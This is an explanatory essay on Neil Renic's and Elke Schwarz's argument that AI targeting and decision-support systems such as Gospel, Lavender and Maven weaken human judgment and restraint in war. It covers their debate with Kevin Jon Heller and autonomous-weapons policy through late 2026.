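# Neil Renic on moral deskilling and human judgment in AI-enabled warfare

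## Background: Renic's work and the human role in AI targeting

Neil Renic is a military ethicist who studies how new weapons change the people who use them. He argues that AI targeting software weakens the judgment and restraint of the soldiers and officers who kill with it, even when a person approves every strike. He developed the main argument with Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned a different danger, weapons that select their own targets. The usual answer is to keep a human in charge of the decision, but Renic and Schwarz doubt that this is enough.

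### Career and main texts

Renic earned his doctorate in international relations at the University of Queensland, according to Just Security's profile *Neil Renic*. His book *Asymmetric Killing* (Oxford University Press, 2020) examines whether the moral rules that permit killing in war still hold when one side's soldiers, especially drone crews, can kill at little or no risk to themselves. *Neil Renic*, a page by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), lists his earlier posts as researcher at the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen and fellow at a peace research institute in Hamburg. He is now a lecturer in ethics at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and remains a fellow of the Copenhagen centre, according to UNSW's *Dr Neil Renic*. Renic is a member of ICRAC, a network of academics that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, so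 he writes as a party to the dispute over them.

Five texts carry the argument, three of them joint:

- 2023, with Schwarz: *Crimes of Dispassion*, a journal article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, meaning violence organised by classification, calculation and routine.
- 2023, with Schwarz: *Inhuman-in-the-Loop*, a blog post that extends the case to software that leaves the approval to a person.
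- 2024, alone: *Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war*, a journal article on algorithms in decisions to use force.
- 2025, with Schwarz: a reply to Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who thinks that critics of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers.
- 2026, alone: Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, a journal article that tests AI against two principles of just war thinking.

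Renic's author page on the international law blog Opinio Juris also lists work he wrote with Schwarz, Jessica Dorsey, Ingvild Bode and Zena Assaad.

The 2023 texts are about conduct within a war. In 2024 and 2026 Renic turned to the question of whether to fight at all. The 2026 article examines the principles that a state should not start a war it is unlikely to win and that it should avoid a limited strike that is likely to grow into open war. He chose these principles because they seem best suited to software that deals in probabilities. If AI does harm even there, the case for using it elsewhere is weaker. He asks which qualities of character a person needs to handle such decisions responsibly, and argues that AI is likely to degrade them. This resembles his claim about targeting, but it concerns ministers and generals.

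The 2024 article also mentions the loss of skill. The Centre for Military Studies explained in *CMS Researcher publishes new article* (2024) that other writers fear people who cede too much authority to computer outputs will become "de-skilled". Renic shares this caution but thinks it does not go far enough. He is more troubled by speed, inflexibility and false confidence, which in his view dull people's sense of the tragedy of violence. He does not build on moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral skills when machines take over the practice that teaches them.

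### From sensor data to strike

Suppose a man lives in a town near a front line. A surveillance drone films him entering a building, a satellite image shows vehicles in the yard, and an intelligence unit picks up his phone signal. An army collects far more of this material each day than its analysts can review, so software does the first sorting. A model trained on earlier data finds that the man's phone has moved together with the phones of known fighters, and that he twice visited a house from which someone later fired mortars. The software combines these features into a target profile, attaches a score and adds him to a list.

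People take over at this point, starting with an officer who checks the entry. A commander, often with a legal adviser, then has to apply international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. The commander must decide whether the man is a combatant or a civilian whom the law protects. The commander must also estimate how much civilian harm the strike would cause, whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected, and whether using another weapon or striking at another hour would spare the neighbours. If the commander approves, a crew fires, and someone afterwards assesses the damage.

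The legal scholar Rosa Villar points out in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a civilian who takes a direct part in fighting loses legal protection only while he does so. Whether the man is a lawful target therefore depends on what he is doing now, and a month of phone records may not show that.

All the software in this story provided decision support. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but leaves the formal decision to people. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven are examples. An autonomous weapon might kill the same man without anyone considering his case individually. A commander would activate the weapon over the town with a stored description of permitted targets, and it would fire when its sensor readings matched that description.

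Renic defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds the same core in the definitions used by the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. Under the ICRC's 2021 definition, an autonomous weapon selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalised target profile. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, and may not know them. Some weapons that fit the definition have been in service for decades, such as the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles.

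Military writers also sort systems by the position of the human:

- In the loop, a person must approve each attack.
- On the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person supervises and can veto.
- Out of the loop, nobody has a part once the system is running.

Decision-support software for targeting keeps a human in the loop by design because it cannot fire. Autonomous weapons put the human on the loop or out of it. The Pentagon's categories are similarly based mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

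These labels describe who can stop an attack, but not how long that person has to decide, what he or she can see, or how often anyone says no. An officer is "in the loop" whether he or she spends ten seconds or two hours on the man's entry before approving it.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, arises in that gap. If the drone footage shows the man unloading groceries but the software gives him a high score, an officer with automation bias discounts the footage. The bias can also lead an officer to treat someone as harmless because the software has not flagged him.

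Villar describes a separate problem that would remain even if nobody suffered from the bias. The software filters the data and picks out the features it treats as relevant, so the officer receives a finished profile without the surrounding circumstances. Even a perfectly sceptical officer would have little information with which to question it. Training people to distrust the machine therefore addresses the bias but does not supply the missing context. Villar objects specifically to the automatic production of targets, and accepts that people can still assess the material for themselves when a tool only displays what it has gathered.

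### Meaningful human control

The British advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, early in the campaign against autonomous weapons. That year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects, agreed to discuss the subject. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the informal expert meetings that followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and fed into the parties' formal meetings. The phrase suited those talks because most states could agree that people should keep some control over force, even without an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

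The law already expects those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to assess whether it is lawful. Despite the agreement on the principle, states have never settled how much human involvement this takes, according to Villar. Some accept "sufficient" or "appropriate" involvement, while others insist on "meaningful" control, a stricter standard that a token press of a button would presumably not meet.

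The United States takes one of the looser positions. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the setting. "Judgment" is also easier to satisfy in advance than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding where and when to release a weapon and then have no control over it during the attack. Even close allies differ, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three formulas among Australia's coalition partners.

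Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records one delegation's demand that states prohibit any system that does not allow meaningful human control. If a treaty adopted that rule, the weapons an army had to give up would depend on how "meaningful" was defined, and a government that has invested heavily in autonomy has good reason to want the word left vague or left out.

Decision-support systems don't fit easily into the talks, which diplomats framed around autonomous weapons. A system that waits for human approval seems, on paper, to meet even the strict standard. Villar thinks the focus on control has drawn attention away from judgment, by which she means a person's actual weighing of the facts against the law. An army could comply with a rule about control even if its people did little of this weighing.

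### Policy at the end of 2026

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. In March, according to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft treaty had risen within a week from over 40 to over 70. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, but they failed. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the 128 parties decide by consensus, so one refusal is enough to block a proposal. On 21 November they agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, leaving its legal status open. Activists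 blamed both the United States and Russia, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed Russia alone.

American policy still rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive sets out when a system needs an extra layer of review and, as Lawfare explains, bans no particular weapon, though many believe it does. A White House memorandum has ordered an update within 90 days, as Tan (2026) noted in July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which an internal memo has set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon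 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In Congress, the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not describe what that judgment would look like. Senators have been more concrete about autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists requirements for human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of how it selected its targets.

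The question of human authorization also reached the courts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, barred their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the court's opinion. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a judge in California had earlier found that the Pentagon acted illegally in punishing the company for its criticism, but that case concerned a different rule. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in Washington on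 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one. Villar sees some ethical value in Anthropic's refusal, but she objects that drawing the line at fully autonomous weapons suggests that a human signature is the main safeguard, when the software that prepares the target for signature may already have removed judgment from the decision.

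## How systematic killing weakens restraint, and the case that machines would do better

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz examine what organised killing has done to the people who carry it out. They are answering a common defence of autonomous weapons, which traces atrocities to cruel or racist individuals and to soldiers who lose control in panic, hate or rage, and concludes that machines ought to behave better because they feel none of this. Renic and Schwarz accept that passion lies behind many atrocities. But people have also planned and administered killing without much feeling, and they think autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate this kind of killing than to prevent it. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) also rejects the defence.

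### The argument of *Crimes of Dispassion*

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. States sometimes organise violence so thoroughly that classifying people, calculating and optimising for their elimination come before everything else. Renic and Schwarz call this "intensified systematization".
2. In the past, such violence put people into fixed categories and hid the differences between them, including differences that decide whether killing them is just.
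3. It also took judgment and responsibility away from the killers, because each of them handled a small part of a process that someone else had authorised.
4. Killing with an autonomous weapon always has this character. The software estimates how probably a person belongs to a category such as "enemy", and attacks when the figure passes a threshold.
5. The target becomes a statistical object. The weapon cannot weigh everything that might make him liable to attack or not, and he has no way to affect how it classifies him.
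6. Operators and commanders adapt to the speed and logic of the system, and find fewer occasions to doubt, object or relent.
7. Restraint in war depends on killers who recognise their targets as human beings and can act on that recognition. Autonomous weapons weaken both, and so put restraint at risk.

Renic and Schwarz do not object to every systematic approach to war. Armies have always organised themselves, and the law of war is itself a set of standard rules, which people value because individual soldiers' judgment has so often failed. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, where the SS sorted prisoners by coloured triangles, but they say they draw no moral equivalence between genocide and autonomous weapons. The camps show the process at its most pathological, which in their view makes milder versions easier to recognise.

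The Vietnam War is one of the milder examples of systematic killing. Robert McNamara, a Ford executive who became US defense secretary, believed that with enough data the United States could make war rational and controllable. The body count was the statistic that mattered, which gave units a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could. They defined "enemy" crudely, treating anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential adversary. An American medic, Wayne Smith, said that the system rewarded death and ruined the soldiers' values. Nobody fully counted the innocent dead, and estimates of all violent deaths, including combatants, range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million.

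In the more recent American drone programme, officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standard slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to remind those involved that it was not target practice. An intelligence source described how analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector", a label for a piece of data. They had already stopped treating him as a person before anyone asked whether killing him was legitimate.

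### Kelman's three processes

To explain how ordinary people come to take part in such systems, Renic and Schwarz use a 1973 article by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Kelman looked for the conditions that weaken people's usual inhibitions against violence, and named authorization, routinization and dehumanization. He did not think hatred was the main cause of mass killing. Suppose a commander releases a swarm of armed drones over a district for two hours, while an operator watches a screen and can veto attacks.

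In Kelman's account of authorization, people more readily condone violence and set their own morality aside when legitimate authorities order it or quietly tolerate it. Renic and Schwarz find a second source of authority in the machine, which seems neutral and smarter than its users. When the software marks a man as hostile, the operator has a few seconds to decide whether to veto the result. She cannot see how the software reached it, and her commander has already chosen to trust the system, so a veto would set her hunch against both. The commander has more time but little more insight. He knows that the weapon passed its tests and that his superiors supplied it, and he can treat what it later does as already decided by them and the engineers.

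Routinization reduces the number of points at which someone has to decide anything. It also draws attention to the details of a task and away from its meaning, so nobody's own part looks much like killing. The operator checks for lost signals and duplicate tracks, and comes to judge a shift by whether she kept up. The commander enters the boundaries of the area, the time window and a confidence threshold. Whether he sets the threshold at 90 or 95 per cent may decide who lives, but on the form it is one of several numbers. The designers and programmers did their share months earlier.

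Dehumanization strips victims of human status, so that moral principles no longer seem to cover them. The operator sees an outlined shape with a score, and the commander perhaps only a tally of engagements. Kelman thought that the process also dehumanizes the perpetrator, who obeys orders and repeats tasks until he no longer acts on his own values. Renic and Schwarz make this second effect central. They describe how a system affects people while they work in it, which differs from moral deskilling in Vallor's sense.

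### How far the history reaches

In Vietnam, people set the quota, did the shooting, and decided that certain clothes marked an enemy. The case shows that a bad measure of success can corrupt the soldiers who work under it. An army could use autonomous weapons without a body count, so the case bears on AI to the extent that armies reward their units for the number of targets they find or strike, which is a question of policy.

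The drone programme seems a better match, because target selection relied heavily on data. But Renic and Schwarz concede in a note that dehumanization in the programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone strikes describe intimacy and psychological strain. The case therefore supports their fears about officials and senior commanders, but counts somewhat against their fears about operators, which rest more on Kelman and on research into automation bias.

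Renic and Schwarz's selection of cases is also a problem, because they chose episodes in which restraint collapsed. They offer no cases of highly systematic targeting under careful rules, which would help show whether systematization itself erodes restraint or whether the policy behind it does.

Kelman's theory does not apply neatly to machines either, because it explains how people overcome their reluctance to kill, and machines have none. This could be good, since the swarm spares many soldiers from becoming perpetrators. It could also be worse than anything in the historical cases, because a leader who wants a massacre would need far fewer people to cooperate. The second argument avoids the weaknesses above because it concerns the technology directly, but it assumes that soldiers refuse such orders often enough to matter.

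### Heller's case for the machine

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that they do. Given how many civilians soldiers deliberately murder each year, he thinks they are far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it, whereas engineers might be able to program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian. His larger complaint is that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his fear and anger in check. No such soldier exists, he argues, and he has a good deal of psychology to back this up:

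- American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
- Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Anxiety nearly doubled the rate at which police officers made wrong decisions in a shooting test, to the point where they shot about one surrendering suspect in five.
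- In an army simulation of combat with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter could not hit six targets out of ten.

Heller finds little evidence that better training corrects people's biases. Neither warning people about their biases nor giving them feedback reliably helps. In one realistic simulation, experienced naval officers judging the threat from approaching aircraft showed the same biases as trainees.

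Two of Heller's real cases are less one-sided than he suggests. In 2021 the American military was expecting a suicide attack from a car of a particular make and model, and its drone strike on a matching car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians, partly because its arches resembled those of a Taliban base. Heller treats both as examples of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. But in both, an organisation matched a place or an object to a profile and stopped looking, which is very close to what Renic and Schwarz fear from machines.

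In the second part of his case, Heller argues that applying the law mostly requires a soldier to recognise things he can see, whereas critics say it requires him to read intentions. A combatant in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or showing a white flag, whatever he may be thinking. Civilians lose protection through specific acts, such as carrying ammunition to the front line. Heller accepts that a person would understand some scenes better than a machine, such as two children playing with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. He also accepts that machines will struggle to judge whether civilian harm is excessive, but he doubts that people judge it any better.

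Heller would still have people choose the kind of target and certify that the weapon can handle the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this before the battle, when they have time to think and tiredness and fear distort judgment less. Heller regards the moment just before a killing as the worst possible time to ask a person for a decision. Renic and Schwarz take nearly the opposite view and value that moment of uncertainty because it leaves room for someone to hold back.

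By this argument, if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation, anyone who refuses to use it owes the additional victims a justification. Heller adds that the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require a state to use the weapon. He notes that some philosophers who object to machines killing without moral reasons still accept that reducing civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override their objection.

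### The 2025 exchange

Schwarz and Renic replied in the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, published in May 2025, and Heller answered them there. Schwarz and Renic agree with Heller that soldiers are deeply flawed, that critics should not treat weapons as if they were people, and that a human supervisor is no cure-all. They first object that he idealises machines, as he accuses others of idealising soldiers. He compares real people with an ideal system, when real systems learn from incomplete or unsuitable data and break down in new conditions. Some of his figures are also weak. His accuracy rate of 94.78 per cent for object recognition comes from a company's material about consumer goods, and his rate of nearly 95 per cent for weapon recognition comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls.

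In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller largely concedes this. He calls the points "well taken" and does not defend the figures. But he says his argument never required a perfect machine, only one that does at least as well as soldiers in a given situation, and that the state that wants to use it must prove that it does. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. This is a good answer, but it is a more limited claim than the one in his 2023 article, which said that fighting with machines would eventually be more humane.

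Schwarz and Renic say much less about whether soldiers can improve. They accuse Heller of treating people as "irredeemably" flawed and war as an engineering problem, but this objection to his tone does not refute his findings. Heller correctly points out that they cite no evidence that training can remove the biases.

They also argue that the law of war assumes human agents and that Heller reduces it to recognising objects. He asks them to explain why obeying it always takes human judgment, and to give an example. Their reply gives no example, although *Crimes of Dispassion* had mentioned counterterrorism and urban warfare, where few enemies wear uniforms. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that even weapons that strictly obeyed the law could clash with its humanitarian ethos, and takes no side on whether machines will outperform soldiers. This kind of objection would stand even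 if Heller were right that they will.

In 2023 Heller argued that autonomous weapons merely carry out their users' intentions, as older weapons did. One example was the CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine that told Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fired on its own. Schwarz and Renic answer that the new systems choose among far more kinds of target, on much broader criteria, so programming one in advance is not the same act as deciding to kill a particular person. Heller quotes their question about this but does not return to the comparison with older weapons. Instead, he asks why a human decision at the moment of killing should make war less violent, and says that they never explain it. This criticism is not quite fair, because they cite *Crimes of Dispassion*, which offers Kelman's processes as the explanation, and Heller does not discuss those processes. However, Kelman's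 account of how restraint fails does not show how much restraint a human presence normally supplies.

Heller's most important question is whether his critics reject the comparison between humans and machines or predict that machines will do worse. If they reject it, they must be willing to forbid a weapon even when it would save civilians, whereas a prediction should be dropped if it proves wrong. Their text contains both positions, as Heller says. Schwarz and Renic call a side-by-side comparison unproductive, and later insist on comparing soldiers with autonomous weapons as they actually perform. The two positions are compatible, because Schwarz and Renic object in principle to killing by something that cannot understand death, and then argue that the weapons would be a flawed solution even if only results mattered. *Crimes of Dispassion* supports this reading, since it locates the danger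 in machines' lack of any capacity for moral judgment, not in how often they fall short. Schwarz and Renic do not say whether they would still refuse a weapon that had clearly been shown to spare civilians. Heller had the last word in the symposium, so they had no chance to answer him there.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that comparing humans with autonomous weapons requires clear benchmarks for human decisions, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller accepts this as a legitimate concern but thinks the psychological studies and the data on marksmanship are enough to make the comparison. Those sources may show that soldiers err often, but they do not give the rate at which an army's existing procedures kill civilians by mistake, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on.

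He also says that his own position is falsifiable and his critics' is not. This is partly true, because no experiment could refute the view that a machine ought not to kill. But a prediction that machines will "one day" do better, with no date, is also hard to refute. And the claim that autonomous weapons dull the moral judgment of the people who use them can be tested, for instance by comparing how often operators and commanders hold back with and without the software.

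The comparison also leaves out how often each side attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly harm civilians in 10 attacks out of 100, and machines in 50 out of 1,000. The machines' error rate is half as high, but five times as many attacks have gone wrong. Schwarz and Renic say that the designers of these systems put speed and volume first, but do not use this point to answer Heller. Heller raises a related concern at the end of his 2023 article, where he worries that wars with fewer casualties will be easier to start and may never end. Someone who cares only about the number of dead could therefore oppose autonomous weapons without appealing to human dignity, but would need evidence that the additional attacks and wars would kill more people than the greater accuracy would save.

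## Why Renic thinks a human in the loop is not enough

The dispute with Heller is about weapons that fire on their own, but in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* Renic and Schwarz apply their argument to software that cannot fire. They wrote the post in late 2023, after the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which the Israeli military was using to find targets in Gaza. Gospel combines intelligence from many sources and suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Analysts, lawyers and commanders then decide whether to attack them.

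Unlike some people, Renic and Schwarz are not reassured by having a human in the loop. They think it makes civilians safer only if the people in the process are committed to restraint and refuse to stretch the category of who may be killed. They use Kelman's three processes to explain how people lose that commitment. They also give more practical reasons why human approval can become a formality, and Renic's 2026 article adds others.

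### Five weaknesses in human approval

Operators rarely understand the system they are supposed to check. Renic and Schwarz doubt that operators know what data it uses, how its designers trained it, how accurate it is, or how its makers define accuracy. Frequent updates can also change its accuracy, so an operator who has learned its typical mistakes may have to relearn them. Training operators could reduce this problem, but Renic and Schwarz say it would have to cover the system's strengths, its weaknesses, and how it changes.

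Training is of little use to an officer who has no time to apply it. Armies value Gospel because it produces targets much faster than analysts could. If recommendations increase tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each recommendation gets a tenth of the attention.

An officer with enough time may still defer to the machine, partly because of automation bias. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe another reason, "moral buffering", which has little to do with trust in the machine. An officer who follows the software and turns out to be wrong can share the blame with the people who chose to use it, instead of having to live with a mistake in his own judgment.

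Action bias is the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be at least as sensible. Renic gives the example of goalkeepers, who tend to dive at a penalty when they could stand still. Action bias differs from deference because a deferential officer would also accept advice to hold fire, while an officer with an action bias leans towards the strike whatever the advice. Targeting software probably makes this bias worse, since it lists targets for officers to approve but doesn't list people to leave alone.

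Finally, Renic and Schwarz argue that the purpose of such systems is to increase the number of targets, not to refine their selection. This is only partly a claim about technology, since an army could use the same software to examine the same number of targets more carefully. How it uses the software depends on its orders, and an Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors "were always pressuring us" for more targets. Commanders can apply that pressure without AI, but analysts working by hand would have run out of targets sooner. Renic and Schwarz accept that Israel had chosen to loosen its targeting rules, but add that a more restrained army would still struggle with systems built for speed and scale.

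### Twenty seconds and forty-five seconds

*Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, is the source of the best-known figure on human approval, about 20 seconds per target. The Lavender system marks people, whereas Gospel suggests objects. Early in the war, according to Abraham, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

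The figure therefore comes from one officer's account of his own habit. Later writers have generalised it, and The Cove attributes it to Israeli personnel as a group. Other testimony points the same way. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

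Abraham's account also shows how little a quick check can achieve. Ynetnews reported that, according to sources, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put its accuracy at 90 per cent. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would include about 100 by mistake. An officer who only confirmed that each target was male would catch any women listed by mistake but would miss all the men.

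The Israeli military rejects this account. In its fullest statement (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026), it says that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the expected civilian harm from that attack. The statement also says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. Replying to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it lists people whom soldiers may attack.

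These accounts conflict less than they seem. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them partly consistent, since in both, software does the initial screening and a person follows. They differ on how much that person does. The IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, and Abraham's source describes what he did, so they could both be true. The IDF could strengthen its case by publishing how long analysts spend on each suggestion and how many they reject, but its statement gives neither figure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests a greater concern with speed than with accuracy, though outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which could mislead even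 a careful analyst.

The American figure comes from Katrina Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg feature on Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) carries an excerpt in which the US military says Maven's algorithms had helped to narrow targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The reported rate was 80 approvals an hour, which works out to an average of 45 seconds each. Nobody timed how long an officer thought about a given target, and colleagues may have spent much longer on it before it reached him.

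The army's ambitions went further. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a research report that gives the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander who made each one personally would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are not strikes, but at that pace the commander would be making most of them only formally.

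### Approval in the Iran war

In 2026 the United States used Maven at full scale against Iran. With its help, the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS argues that this speed need not reduce the quality of judgment, because people still validate the AI's labels. It also quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, as saying that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

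The best reply to the complaint about time is that if software gathers the information, an officer can finish sooner and still think for longer. But an army can also use the hours it saves on more targets, and a tenfold increase in targets suggests that much of the saved time was used that way.

Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Manson about her book on the programme. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson identified six points in the American decision process where a person took part. With Maven, computers replaced the person at three of these points and reduced them to a supervisor at a fourth. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. Manson said the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm a target before anyone could judge whether commanders vet targets properly.

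She was more pessimistic in May, when she told GZERO Media (2026) that large language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with military AI, also warns that operators may increasingly confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it. The Cove's article, written for Australian officers, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's model, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has to invent a procedure on the spot. These are informed opinions, but they do not measure how often officers approve targets they should have refused.

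### What Renic would count as control

Renic's 2026 article gives his clearest account of control, although it is about governments deciding whether to use force rather than soldiers choosing targets. In it, he cites the 20 seconds and calls Lavender an imperfect parallel. He uses "control" to mean both the inclination to reason ethically and the capacity to step in and override the system. An official therefore lacks control if they have a working veto but never think of using it, or if they have serious doubts but no time or authority to act on them.

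Renic recommends that governments keep some "slack" in their decision-making, meaning room for people to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. He accepts that this makes the process less efficient. But during the Covid pandemic, supply chains that companies had optimised to hold just enough stock broke down when conditions changed, and he thinks an over-optimised decision process would be brittle in the same way.

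In targeting, slack might mean a minimum review time or a cap on the number of recommendations one officer handles in an hour. The Cove similarly proposes a second officer for strikes above a set level of risk. It also suggests that the legal officer ask the commander what he would check if he had ten more seconds. Such rules would do little harm in a planned attack on a building that will still be there tomorrow, but they would be dangerous for a crew defending a ship against a missile. Renic's own subject, the decision to go to war, usually allows much more time than either.

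He also wants governments to test their systems for "suffocation points", the places in a chain of decisions where people can no longer exercise meaningful control. Researchers would study which interfaces preserve users' agency and which encourage bad habits. Renic does not design such a test, but an army could run one by mixing false recommendations into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. This would show whether officers can catch errors. It would show little about whether they would decline a lawful but unnecessary strike, and declining such strikes is a large part of what Renic means by restraint.

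### Limits set before deployment

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) agrees that a human in the loop may control very little, since someone can press the button without understanding the machine or the situation. But he denies that control requires a person to be present during the attack. He argues that if a commander restricts how a weapon operates and what it may target before releasing it, the weapon extends the commander's will, and the commander remains responsible for what it does even when nobody can recall it. He contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, and argues that some definitions of meaningful human control are disguised bans on autonomous weapons.

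One of his examples is a smart thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. The owner puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. Wood says that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout but failed in a duty to the colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

Renic would describe the case differently. He counts the inclination to reason ethically as part of control, so he would see forgetting the colleague as itself a failure of control. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means, but it affects what each man would look for. Wood's account identifies who is responsible for the harm, while Renic wants to know whether working with the system has made that person less likely to think of the colleague at all.

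Limits set in advance answer the complaint about time, since a commander can consider them for days. But circumstances change. Villar objects that nobody can foresee everything a weapon will encounter, and that limits set beforehand may not fit a person whose legal status depends on what he is doing at that moment. Wood's argument is therefore most convincing where a commander can predict who will be present, as on the open sea. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith. This is reasonable for a theory of control, but it leaves out cases like Gaza, where Renic and Schwarz think the army had already given up restraint.

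### Heller on human-machine teams

Heller discusses decision-support software in his 2025 reply, but in response to Bo, not Renic. Bo worries that such software can "hamper" its users' autonomy by shaping their choices. Heller concedes that it can, and says that Israel's reliance on Gospel and Lavender is cause for concern. But he thinks "enable" would be the better word if the software helped soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately and so spared civilians. He considers it an empirical question which of the two happens more often.

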